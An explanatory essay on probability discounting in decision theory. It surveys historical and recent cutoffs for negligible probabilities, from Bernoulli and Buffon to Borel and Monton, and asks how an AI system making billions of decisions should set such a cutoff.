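# How small a probability may an AI system ignore when it makes billions of decisions?

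## What does it mean to ignore a small probability, and why would anyone do it?

An agent who follows the rule of probability discounting picks a cutoff probability and decides as though anything less likely could not happen. Eighteenth-century writers proposed the rule to deal with a puzzle about gambling. Philosophers have recently revived it, mainly to stop remote chances of gigantic payoffs from determining what a sensible agent does. Most of them had in mind a single person who meets such chances now and then over a lifetime. But when an AI system handles billions of requests, a chance too small to notice in one decision can become a near certainty over all of them.

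### Expected value

Probability discounting amends a more basic rule, which is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = $10, so under this rule it is better than a sure $8 and worse than a sure $12. Philosophers and economists usually replace dollars with utility, a measure of how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility maximisation as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of how to choose means to one's ends.

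One reason to follow the rule is that someone who plays the $100 ticket thousands of times will very probably average close to $10 a play. But Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, points out that this argument works only if the run is long enough for the rare outcomes to turn up. In her example, Satan visits Pascal every fifty years and offers to flip a heavily biased coin. Heads brings humanity bliss on a vast number of planets, and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of torment. Even if Pascal and his descendants accept all 20 million offers, the chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros). If Satan promises enough happy planets, agents who maximise expected value will accept every time, and the result will almost certainly be a billion years of torment with no bliss.

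### Pascal's mugging and the St. Petersburg game

A less cosmic version of the problem is called Pascal's mugging. It grew out of informal discussions by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a well-known form of it in 2009. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) happy days in exchange for a little money. Suppose you think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion. The expected gain is 10<sup>18</sup> × 10<sup>−15</sup> = 1,000 happy days, which is surely worth more than the money he wants. If you find him less credible, he can name a bigger number. As long as your probability stays above zero and shrinks more slowly than the promise grows, some promise will be big enough to make the expected gain worth more than the money.

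Some defenders of expected value deny that the probability shrinks so slowly. According to Kosonen, the philosopher Peter Baumann argues that it should fall faster than the payoff rises. The economist Robin Hanson suggests reducing the probability according to how many people's existence supposedly depends on you, since in a world with that many people very few can hold such a position. Kosonen replies to Hanson by having the stranger promise the days to you alone, because it is less surprising for a person to have great control over their own future. That reply seems right against Hanson, but it doesn't address Baumann's argument.

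The older puzzle is the St. Petersburg game, which the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. In the standard version, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and collects 2<sup>n</sup> dollars, where n is the number of flips. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so each possible length of game adds 2<sup>n</sup> × 1/2<sup>n</sup> = 1 dollar to the expected value. Since n has no upper limit, the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. An agent who maximises expected money would pay any finite price for one round, although half of all rounds pay $2. Bernoulli thought that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins.

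Rounds of up to 20 flips contribute $20 to the game's infinite expected value. The rest comes from longer rounds, which together have a probability of less than one in a million. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot of it, which makes the game's expected utility finite. Kosonen notes that the puzzle returns if the prize is something that doesn't lose its worth in this way, such as (perhaps) days of life.

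### Fanaticism

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, which means preferring an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough payoff to any certain finite good, however large. Formally, for every probability p above zero and every finite utility u, there is some larger utility U such that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the fanatic gives up a guaranteed Utopia for a tiny chance at Mega Utopia, provided that Mega Utopia is sufficiently better. Maximising expected utility leads to fanaticism whenever utility has no upper limit.

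Fanaticism is harder to avoid than its name suggests. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 trades the ticket has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and the person dies that night.

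To avoid ending up there, one has to refuse some trade or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call the view that the long shot is better "recklessness" (it is nearly the same thing as fanaticism), and the view that some trade is not worth making however much the devil adds "timidity". They find both implausible. Someone who ignores small probabilities is timid in this sense. With an illustrative cutoff of one in a million, the dying person would make the first 13,808 trades and then refuse the next one no matter what the devil offered. That is an odd place to stop, since the ticket in hand is almost worthless by then.

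Fanaticism also arises when an agent is unsure which moral theory is correct. One popular proposal treats this like any other uncertainty. The agent multiplies each theory's score for an action by its credence (degree of confidence) in that theory, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains one collapsed person. The room on the left is shut, and there is a 50% chance that its four residents are still inside. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores left at −1 and right at −2, and 0.01 credence in a theory of absolute duties, which scores left at −10,000 and right at −1,000. The totals are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes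 right, even though it has 0.99 credence in the theory that favors left.

This result depends on putting both theories' scores on one numerical scale. The weighted sum requires that assumption, and Szabo and colleagues grant it. A cutoff on probabilities would not have changed the robot's choice, because a credence of 1 in 100 is far above any cutoff that philosophers have seriously proposed. Szabo and colleagues instead replace the weighted sum with the credence-weighted median of each room's scores, and the robot then goes left.

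### Nicolaus Bernoulli's proposal

Bernoulli proposed his own solution to the St. Petersburg game in a letter of 1714, where he wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they promise a great deal. Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, and named it Nicolausian discounting. In his version, an agent sets very small probabilities to zero, regardless of the utilities involved, and then maximises expected utility with the rest. Monton objects that in cases like the two above, people who maximise expected utility without discounting will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. An agent who discounts gives the mugger nothing, whatever he promises, and the St. Petersburg game is worth about $20 to a player who ignores rounds of more than 20 flips.

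Kosonen notes that one supporter of discounting small probabilities, the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith, thinks rationality permits it but does not require it. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for discounting, which is that evidence about very improbable outcomes is often too coarse to give them a determinate probability.

A rule for ignoring small probabilities must also specify what has to be improbable. The simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, applies the cutoff to outcomes. The agent removes every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and computes expected utility as usual. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) gives a counterexample in which someone draws a whole number at random from −1 up to some enormous figure and pays you that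 many dollars. You would be foolish to turn the game down, but every outcome is below the cutoff, so naive discounting leaves you with nothing to evaluate. Naive discounting also makes an agent indifferent between a free lottery ticket and no ticket if the chance of winning is small enough.

State discounting applies the cutoff to states of the world, the different ways things might turn out that determine what each option yields. The difference matters when several improbable states lead to the same outcome, since the outcome may be fairly likely even though each state is not. Kosonen shows that this version can make preferences circular. Suppose the cutoff is 0.02 and a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random. Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise.

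- Between A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 make the same difference and so form one state with probability 0.02. That state counts, and A wins with an expected $20 against $10.
- Between B and C, only the number 1 stands apart. Its probability of 0.01 is below the cutoff, and B wins with $10 against $1.
- Between A and C, the numbers 1 and 2 have different consequences, so they form two states of 0.01 each. The agent ignores both, and C wins with $1 against nothing.

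Tail discounting avoids both problems. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the two ends. An outcome is in the top end if the probability of getting something at least that good is below the cutoff, and in the bottom end if the probability of getting something at least that bad is below it. In Pruss's number game, this removes a few of the lowest and highest numbers. Pruss's own variant keeps the extreme outcomes but values them as if they were no more extreme than the point where the ends begin. Beckstead and Thomas regard tail discounting as more defensible than the usual formulation, though they still reject it. Kosonen explains at length how a well-chosen series of offers can lead agents who use tail discounting to pay for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise version either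 gives verdicts much like the fanatic's or produces circular preferences.

### What repetition does to a small probability

So far the agent has been looking at one choice at a time. Write N for the decision volume, the number of decisions counted together, and p for the probability that any one of them leads to some particular outcome. If the chances are independent, meaning that what happens in one decision has no bearing on the others, then the outcome fails to occur in a given decision with probability 1 − p, and fails to occur in all N of them with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The probability that it occurs at least once is therefore

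1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

When Np is small, this probability is very nearly Np, so doubling the number of decisions roughly doubles the risk. The approximation becomes inaccurate as Np approaches 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but Np is still the expected number of occurrences. Here is the arithmetic for a chance of one in a million.

| Decisions (N) | Probability of at least one occurrence | Expected occurrences (Np) |
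|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.09995% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | practically 100% | 1,000 |

An agent that checks each decision separately, and ignores any outcome with a probability below, say, two in a million, will ignore the outcome in every row of this table. That includes the last row, where it should expect the outcome to happen a thousand times.

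Probabilities that are each small enough to ignore can add up to a large one. In one of Kosonen's cases, somebody fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The falling bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person, so each of them could reasonably ignore the danger, yet it will probably hit someone. In another, an asteroid is on course for Earth and many separate defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody fires, although together they would very probably have succeeded. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats wearing a seatbelt as a way to reduce an overall risk, which explains the habit better than the danger of any single trip does.

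Pruss thinks this accumulation of small chances is the biggest objection to discounting. He suggests applying the trimming to whole policies, rules that settle how an agent responds in every case of a given kind, so that a chance that recurs often enough is not trimmed. Some remote possibilities are still negligible under this approach, such as Satan's coin over all 20 million flips. The chances also don't add up when an agent pays the same mugger a million times, because he either has magical powers every time or never has them.

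A cutoff can be too high or too low. If it is too high, the agent ignores something that will almost certainly happen in at least one of its N decisions, like the bullet hitting someone. If it is too low, the mugger's promise stays in the calculation, and an outcome that will almost certainly never happen in any of the N decisions can determine all of them. Lowering the cutoff makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. A person who makes a modest number of risky choices may be able to find a cutoff that mostly avoids both. It is much less clear whether the same cutoff would suit an AI system that makes billions of decisions, or whether the system's cutoff should fall as the number of decisions grows, and if so, how far.

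## Where do the proposed cutoffs come from?

The first cutoffs were meant for judges. In *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), a founding work of probability theory, Nicolaus's uncle Jacob Bernoulli wrote that people can rarely be completely certain, so they must treat what is only "morally certain" as if it were certain. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, by Neugebauer, explains that "moral" then referred to opinion and belief rather than exact reasoning. Something is morally certain if its probability is so close to 1 that nobody can perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is no bigger than that difference. Bernoulli wanted magistrates to set the level, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that a judge could not favor one side. Later writers chose their own cutoffs, and most of them based these on what people do not worry about.

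### Buffon and the fear of death

In a 1777 essay, the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon argued for a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) translates the essay into English. Buffon distinguished physical certainty from moral certainty, which is a lower grade. His example of physical certainty was tomorrow's sunrise. If the world is 6,000 years old, the sun has risen about 2.19 million times, and he put the odds that it will rise again at 2<sup>2,189,999</sup> to 1. He admitted that it is hard to say where moral certainty begins.

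Buffon based his cutoff on the fear of death. He argued that nothing affects people more than this fear, yet a healthy man does not spend the day afraid that he will die before tomorrow. Buffon's mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours. He chose that age because a man of 56 has mature reason and plenty of experience. Buffon concluded that if a chance of about 1 in 10,000 does not justify even the fear of death, it cannot justify any weaker fear or any hope, and we should count it as zero.

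Buffon meant this cutoff to cover "all the games, the bets, the perils, the risks". He also used it as a standard of evidence. When something with an unknown but constant cause has happened 14 times in a row, he put the odds that it will happen again at 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 to 1. That is better than 10,000 to 1, so by his standard we may be morally certain of it.

Buffon sent the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who liked the method but suggested a smaller number, 1 in 100,000, because mortality tables include people who are already ill and not free of fear. Buffon granted that the odds for a healthy man might be a little better than 10,000 to 1 but saw no need to go as far as 100,000, and he added that the difference would not affect his main conclusions. He was right at least about the St. Petersburg game, where a player who ignores every payoff less likely than 1 in 10,000 values a round at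 about $13, and one who uses Bernoulli's cutoff values it at about $16.

### Gibbon's objection

The historian Edward Gibbon agreed that people are as calm as Buffon said, but he attributed their calm to thoughtlessness. If a public lottery were about to select one of 10,000 people for immediate death, and you were one of them, you would be uneasy, even though Buffon said to count that probability as zero. The 56-year-old's calm may only show that he isn't thinking about death, in which case it is poor evidence that he can reasonably ignore the risk.

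His calm may also be sensible for a reason unrelated to the size of the probability. A healthy man usually can't do much today about his chance of dying today, so worrying would gain him little. But someone deciding whether to take a risk can turn it down.

Buffon had tried to answer a similar objection. A man who accepts a large deposit from a friend writes a note about it the same day, which seems pointless if the probability of sudden death is too small to consider. Buffon replied that the man writes it out of honesty and for his friend's peace of mind, not because he fears dying. But the note could hardly reassure the friend if there were no chance that he would need it.

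Buffon also conceded that hope and fear probably don't follow probabilities precisely, but said he was measuring the reasons for these feelings, not the feelings themselves. This reply undermines his argument, which begins with how a man of 56 feels. If feelings are unreliable guides to probability, the man's calm doesn't show which probabilities are too small to matter. One could likewise object to Gibbon that the lottery frightens people more than it should. That would still leave two opposite feelings about one probability, and Buffon's method offers no way to choose between them.

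The probabilities people ignore vary with the setting. Neugebauer asked experimental subjects what they would pay for versions of the St. Petersburg game with different maximum lengths. They offered no more for versions that could run past six tosses of tails, and he concluded that they neglected outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. He considers this reasonable for people with limited ability to calculate. That may be true when the stakes are a few euros, but 1 in 64 would be far too high a cutoff for deadly risks.

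### One day at a time

Another weakness of Buffon's number is that it depends on a unit of time. It is the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within one day, but nothing in Buffon's argument favors the day over the hour or the week. Such a man presumably doesn't wake up afraid of dying within those periods either, and at the same rate they would have given cutoffs of about 1 in 240,000 for the hour and 1 in 1,400 for the week. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a forum essay that surveys possible cutoffs, credits the blogger Scott Alexander with the general point that people can divide a risk into pieces as small as they like, so it is unclear whether the risk falls above or below a cutoff.

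The small risks add up here too. If the daily risk stays at 1 in 10,000, the chance of dying within a year is 1 − 0.9999<sup>365</sup>, or about 3.6%, and within ten years it is about 31%. For a real man of 56 it would be higher, since the risk grows with age. It may be reasonable for him to ignore the chance of dying today, but ignoring a 31% chance of dying in the next ten years would be a serious mistake when, for example, he decides whether to make a will.

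One of Buffon's own examples also shows how chances he counts as nothing can add up. In a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks, he says, a man who buys a single ticket has no hope at all. If the man insists on hoping and buys a ticket in a similar lottery every day, Buffon proposes to cure him by betting him at even odds that he will die before he wins. But if that bet is fair, the man has about an even chance of winning the prize during his lifetime.

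Buffon noticed elsewhere that the number of trials matters. He had a child play 2,048 rounds of the St. Petersburg game, with prizes starting at 1 écu instead of 2. The average payout was 4.91 écus, and no round paid more than 256. From the pattern of results, Buffon worked out that the average should rise by about half an écu each time the number of rounds doubles, because rare runs are more likely to turn up in a longer series. That dependence on the number of rounds is hard to reconcile with a single cutoff for all cases.

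The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher of the same period, proposed a cutoff of 1 in 144,768. As Kosonen recounts, this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, and Condorcet thought such a difference would not worry anyone. Using an increase in risk, rather than the whole risk as Buffon did, seems an improvement, since decisions usually raise or lower an existing risk. But Condorcet's figure, like Buffon's, covers only a single day. Over a year, the difference comes to about one extra death for every 400 men, which a life insurer would have to take into account.

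### Borel's three scales

Shafer and Vovk (2006) report in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* that by 1939 the French mathematician Émile Borel had settled on three cutoffs for a negligible probability: 10<sup>−6</sup> on the human scale, 10<sup>−15</sup> on the terrestrial scale, and 10<sup>−50</sup> on the cosmic scale. The TalkOrigins Archive, a website that answers creationist arguments, sets out the reasons he gave in a popular book, *Probability and Life* (1943).

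Borel based his human scale on traffic deaths in Paris before the Second World War, which ran at one per million. This must be a daily rate, because a yearly one would mean only about three deaths a year in a city of nearly three million people. Borel therefore started much as Buffon had, with a daily danger that people accept without much thought. Even this smaller risk would come to roughly a thousand deaths a year across the city. The officials in charge of the streets could not ignore that many deaths, even though each Parisian might reasonably ignore the risk when going out.

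For the terrestrial scale, Borel divided the human cutoff of 10<sup>−6</sup> by the world's population, which he took to be about a billion, to get 10<sup>−15</sup>. This keeps the risk to the whole population at the human cutoff. If each of a billion people has a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup> of suffering some misfortune, the probability that anyone suffers it is about 10<sup>−6</sup>, which was one Parisian's risk from traffic on one day.

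Borel used the cosmic scale to ask whether physical laws, such as those of Newtonian mechanics or the propagation of light, could be wrong. He supposed 10<sup>9</sup> observable stars and 10<sup>20</sup> possible human observations of them, which gives 10<sup>29</sup> opportunities for an exception to appear. Even over all those opportunities, an exception with a probability of 10<sup>−50</sup>, his cutoff, would have only about one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of appearing. He added a "supercosmic" scale for even less likely events, such as a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen separating by chance into the two halves of its container.

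So Borel lowered the cutoff as the number of opportunities grew. Creationists have missed this and cited 10<sup>−50</sup> as "Borel's law", a universal limit below which nothing can ever happen, to argue that life could not have arisen by chance. The TalkOrigins Archive replies that Borel never stated such a law, and that he chose his cutoffs to fit particular physical problems. He also denied that one could treat the origin of life as a matter of pure chance.

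Borel's reasoning applies to AI systems, though he did not have them in mind. His human-scale cutoff is one in a million, the same probability as in the previous section's table, where a billion decisions produced about a thousand occurrences.

### Practical impossibility

Borel was mainly concerned with how probabilities relate to the observable world, not with how people should gamble. A fair coin could produce any sequence of heads and tails, even a million heads in a row, so no sequence can strictly refute the hypothesis that a coin is fair. In 1843 the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot answered that probability theory gains empirical meaning only when we treat events of vanishingly small probability as impossible. For example, he regarded it as physically impossible for a heavy cone to stand balanced on its tip, although it could in theory.

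What later authors called Cournot's principle is the claim that an event with a very small probability will not happen if we have singled it out in advance. The last condition is essential. When someone throws a cup of sand, each particular grain has a negligible chance of hitting the ground first, but one of them will. (The grains are an example from Borel's contemporary Jacques Hadamard.)

Shafer and Vovk distinguish a strong form of the principle, that an event of very small probability will not happen on a particular trial, from a weak form, that it will happen very rarely over repeated trials. Borel held the strong form, and so did Andrei Kolmogorov, whose *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1933) gave probability theory its modern axioms. He wrote that if an event has a very small probability, one can be practically certain that it will not occur when one carries out the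 experiment only once.

The words "only once" limit what anyone can infer from this. Jacob Bernoulli had proved that in a long enough series of independent trials, an event's frequency will very probably be close to its probability. Together with Cournot's principle, this theorem implies that an event with a one-in-a-million chance in each trial is practically certain to happen at some point in a billion independent trials. Kolmogorov's view is therefore a reason against an AI system ignoring such an event in each of its billion decisions.

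Cournot's principle also doesn't depend on the stakes. It is a rule for when a scientist should reject a hypothesis, so it concerns what to believe. Someone can be practically certain that a gun is unloaded and still have good reason not to point it at anyone, because being wrong would be much worse than the slight inconvenience of pointing it elsewhere. The philosopher Mitchell Barrington lists Borel alongside Buffon, Condorcet and Monton as endorsing probability discounting. That is plainly right about Buffon, who applied his cutoff to bets and dangers, but it seems less clear about Borel, who was mainly concerned with when to regard an event as practically impossible.

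### Recent proposals

Monton's cutoff is definitely part of a rule for making decisions. Kosonen reports that Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, which is about the chance of getting 51 heads in a row. This is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's cutoff, but it makes little difference in the St. Petersburg game. The game would be worth about $50 to a player who used Monton's cutoff and $13 to one who used Buffon's.

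The choice of cutoff matters more with Pascal's mugger. The chance that he is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion, which is twice Monton's cutoff, so someone using that cutoff would still have to hand over the money. Someone using Buffon's cutoff would not. Kosonen, crediting Beckstead and Thomas, points out a more general problem. Suppose the cutoff is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion and utility has no upper limit. Then for any finite good you could have for certain, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of some larger finite payoff is better. This hardly seems less fanatical than pursuing a slightly smaller chance. Kosonen thinks a vague cutoff might make the problem somewhat less serious.

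According to Kosonen, Monton considers the cutoff subjective within reason, meaning that reasonable people can use different cutoffs, though not just any number will do. This is more candid than trying to derive a universal cutoff from mortality tables, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt 1 in 2 quadrillion. It is also an awkward basis for an AI system's cutoff, because whoever chose the number would be choosing it for all the system's users, many of whom might reasonably have chosen a different one.

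The philosopher Christian Tarsney derives a cutoff from a theory of choice instead. As *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* summarises his view, an agent is usually very unsure how much value the world will contain regardless of what the agent does. Given this background uncertainty, a tiny chance of an enormous payoff may not make an option stochastically dominant, meaning at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some. In that case, the agent may rationally decline the long shot even if it has the higher expected utility. The cutoff depends on how large the background uncertainty is compared with the value of the safer option, and Tarsney has suggested about 1 in 1 billion for practical purposes. He permits people to ignore smaller probabilities but does not say they should.

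The same essay describes the writer Kaj Sotala's proposal that you may ignore a probability if you expect the event to happen less than once in your lifetime. The cutoff then depends on how often you face that kind of chance. Commenters objected that you might want the expected number of occurrences of a really bad event to be well below one, and that any particular level looks arbitrary.

The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, thought there is usually no good theoretical reason to pick 10<sup>−5</sup> over 10<sup>−10</sup>. This seems a fair criticism of Buffon and Condorcet, who based their cutoffs on what people happen not to worry about. Borel and Sotala do have a reason to prefer one number to another, which is that some events have more opportunities to happen than others. Their proposals still need a starting point, and Borel took his from the habits of Parisians.

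| Author | Cutoff | Basis | Unit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Bernoulli | 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 | Decision of the magistrates | One judgment | Proof in court |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a man of 56 dies | One day | Moral certainty, including in bets and dangers |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | Buffon's method, applied to healthy people | One day | Amending Buffon's cutoff |
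| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference in risk of death between ages 47 and 37 | One day | Identifying negligible risks |
| Borel, human scale | 10<sup>−6</sup> | Traffic deaths in Paris | One person, apparently for one day | Practical impossibility |
| Borel, terrestrial scale | 10<sup>−15</sup> | Human scale divided by world population | One person among a billion | Practical impossibility |
| Borel, cosmic scale | 10<sup>−50</sup> | Number of stars times possible observations, with a wide margin | One observation among 10<sup>29</sup> | Practical impossibility |
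| Tarsney | About 1 in 1 billion | Uncertainty about how much value exists anyway | One choice | Permission to decline long shots |
| Sotala | Varies with the person | Fewer than one expected occurrence | One lifetime | Choosing between options |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Personal judgment, within reason | One possibility in one decision | Choosing between options |

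## Should the cutoff be fixed, or fall as decisions multiply?

The proposed cutoffs differ enormously in how much harm they would allow if an AI system applied them separately to each of a billion independent decisions. In this table, every decision has a probability just below the cutoff of causing the same harm.

| Cutoff | Probability | Expected occurrences in a billion decisions, at most | Probability of at least one |
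|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | practically 100% |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | about 6,900 | practically 100% |
| Borel, human scale | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| Tarsney | about 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| Borel, terrestrial scale | 10<sup>−15</sup> | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 in 10 million | 5 in 10 million |

With Buffon's cutoff, a system that gives medical advice could ignore a type of mistake that kills 100,000 people. That figure is an upper limit, since many decisions carry a much smaller chance of the harm or none at all. But it covers only one kind of harm, and a system that ignores ten kinds could allow ten times as many deaths. Ignoring a harm is also different from accepting it. The advice might save enough lives to be worth giving despite the mistakes, but nobody can know that without counting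 the mistakes.

### Seatbelts

A driver can make the same error on a smaller scale. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the risk of dying in a car at about one in a million per 500 miles, or 1 in 500 million per mile. Suppose a driver ignores any risk below 1 in 100 million. If she considers a 500-mile trip as a whole, the risk is a hundred times her cutoff, so she wears a seatbelt, which takes almost no effort. If she considers one mile at a time, the risk is only a fifth of her cutoff, so she sees no reason to wear it. By reasoning this way at every mile, she drives all 500 miles without a belt, which she would judge a mistake if she considered the whole trip. Over 50 years at 10,000 miles a year, she ignores a total risk of about 1 in 1,000.

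She might notice that if she can skip the belt now, she can skip it a mile later for the same reason. That is a good practical reason to form the habit of wearing it, but it doesn't repair the rule. A driver whose current choice doesn't affect her later ones would apply the rule correctly each time and still go the whole way without a belt.

A much lower cutoff would protect her better. With Monton's, she would have to divide the trip into pieces of about 0.4 millimetres before she could ignore the risk in each one, and nobody decides whether to wear a seatbelt that often. How much trouble a fixed cutoff causes therefore depends on how finely an agent's actual decisions divide the risk, and an AI system that answers a billion separate requests divides it very finely.

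### Parfit on small chances

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit listed ignoring small chances among common mistakes in moral arithmetic. He thought we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when the stakes are very high or when people will take the chance very many times. He asked readers to imagine nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each of the many components in a reactor might have a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With 100 reactors that each have 100 such components, the engineers would run this risk 10,000 times a day, and we should expect a catastrophe about every 100 days.

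Parfit's point about repetition is compatible with a cutoff, provided that people compare the cutoff with the right total, but his point about stakes is not. If no chance is small enough to ignore when enough is at stake, Pascal's mugger only has to promise more, and the agent is back to maximising expected value. So someone who wants to refuse the mugger can accept Parfit's point about repetition but has to put some limit on his point about stakes.

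### Isaacs and Nicholas Smith

Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, defended discounting as a way to deal with the Pasadena game. In this relative of the St. Petersburg game, gains alternate with losses, so the expected value depends on the order in which one adds them. Smith argued that rationality doesn't require people to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. An agent can therefore cut off the least likely outcomes, which he calls truncation, and the rest of the game has an ordinary expected value.

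Yoaav Isaacs objected in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016) that this permits arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward, unless Smith gives up dominance reasoning (the rule against choosing an option that is sometimes worse than another and never better). Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million, and someone offers him a cent to accept a 1 in 2 million chance of death. He will accept, and if he accepts 10 million such offers, he will earn at most $100,000 and have a 99.3% chance of dying. Smaller payments would reduce the reward, and more offers would bring his chance of death as close to 100% as you like.

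Smith can answer this example because his principle doesn't set one cutoff for all decisions. It holds that every decision problem has some probability below which the agent may ignore outcomes. Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint that applies Smith's idea to AI agents, notes that the cutoff may differ between problems and between agents. Ten million gambles offered together are a different problem from one gamble, so a smaller cutoff can apply to them. For any finite number of gambles, some cutoff will be small enough. This is presumably why Smith's reply, *Infinite Decisions and Rationally Negligible Probabilities* (2016), discusses at length whether infinite decisions are legitimate. Smith also denied that the implication Isaacs found is undesirable.

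This solution works best if all the offers arrive together. If they arrive one at a time over many years, it is unclear whether the agent faces 10 million small problems or one big one. Requests to an AI system also arrive one at a time. Smith permits agents to use a smaller cutoff for a larger problem but gives no rule for how much smaller it should be, so an agent could choose a poor cutoff or not lower it at all.

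### The case for a fixed cutoff

A fixed cutoff can work for many decisions if it is low enough. With Monton's cutoff, an agent could make 2 billion decisions before the total risk from one ignored harm reached one in a million, and 2 trillion before it reached one in a thousand. Designers who know roughly how many decisions a system will ever make could use that number once, to set a low enough cutoff, and then leave the cutoff alone. The disadvantage is that such a low cutoff keeps many remote possibilities in the calculation, including the mugger's one-in-a-quadrillion promise.

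Another argument for a fixed cutoff is that a gamble's value depends on what might happen and how likely it is, not on how many other decisions the agent makes. If a one-in-a-billion risk is worth taking for some benefit, it should be worth taking on a busy day as well as a quiet one. Nicholas Smith discusses a principle of this kind called evaluative compositionality. Under this principle, the value an ideally rational agent places on a gamble depends only on the values of its possible outcomes and their probabilities.

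Smith himself rejects the principle as a requirement of rationality, since truncation violates it to a limited extent. Discounters can therefore rely on it only with qualification. But a cutoff that changes with the workload seems to violate it more seriously, because an agent would value the same gamble differently at different times.

Razdan proposes a basis for the cutoff that doesn't involve the number of decisions. An agent should ignore any hypothesis less likely than a serious failure of its own reasoning, such as one caused by faulty hardware or deception. Evidence for such a hypothesis would always be better evidence that the agent's reasoning had failed. Razdan suggests the probability of failure might be 10<sup>−10</sup> or less in a well-designed AI system.

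This may be a sensible limit on what the system can learn in a single case, but it doesn't limit how often something happens. Over a billion decisions, an event with a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> per decision has a 9.5% chance of happening at least once. Razdan also says that designers may set the cutoff higher than the probability of failure to add a margin of safety. A higher cutoff gives more protection against people who make fantastic promises, his main concern, but the system then ignores more possible accidents.

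### The case for lowering it

The main reason to lower the cutoff as decisions multiply is that no fixed cutoff is low enough for every number of decisions. Pruss points out that the number of decisions could be very large, because everyone should assign a non-negligible chance to eternal life.

An agent with a volume-relative cutoff sets a risk budget, the total probability it may ignore, and lowers the cutoff for each decision as the number of decisions rises. With a budget of one in a million, an agent that makes a billion decisions would use a cutoff of about 10<sup>−15</sup> for each. Borel used essentially the same method to set his terrestrial scale.

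The total risk from any one ignored harm then stays within the budget, however many decisions the system makes. But if the number of decisions has no limit, dividing the budget equally among them leaves a cutoff of zero, so the agent ignores nothing. Anyone who takes Pruss's remark about eternal life literally, and counts every decision in that life, would have to give up discounting altogether.

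### Applying the cutoff to the total

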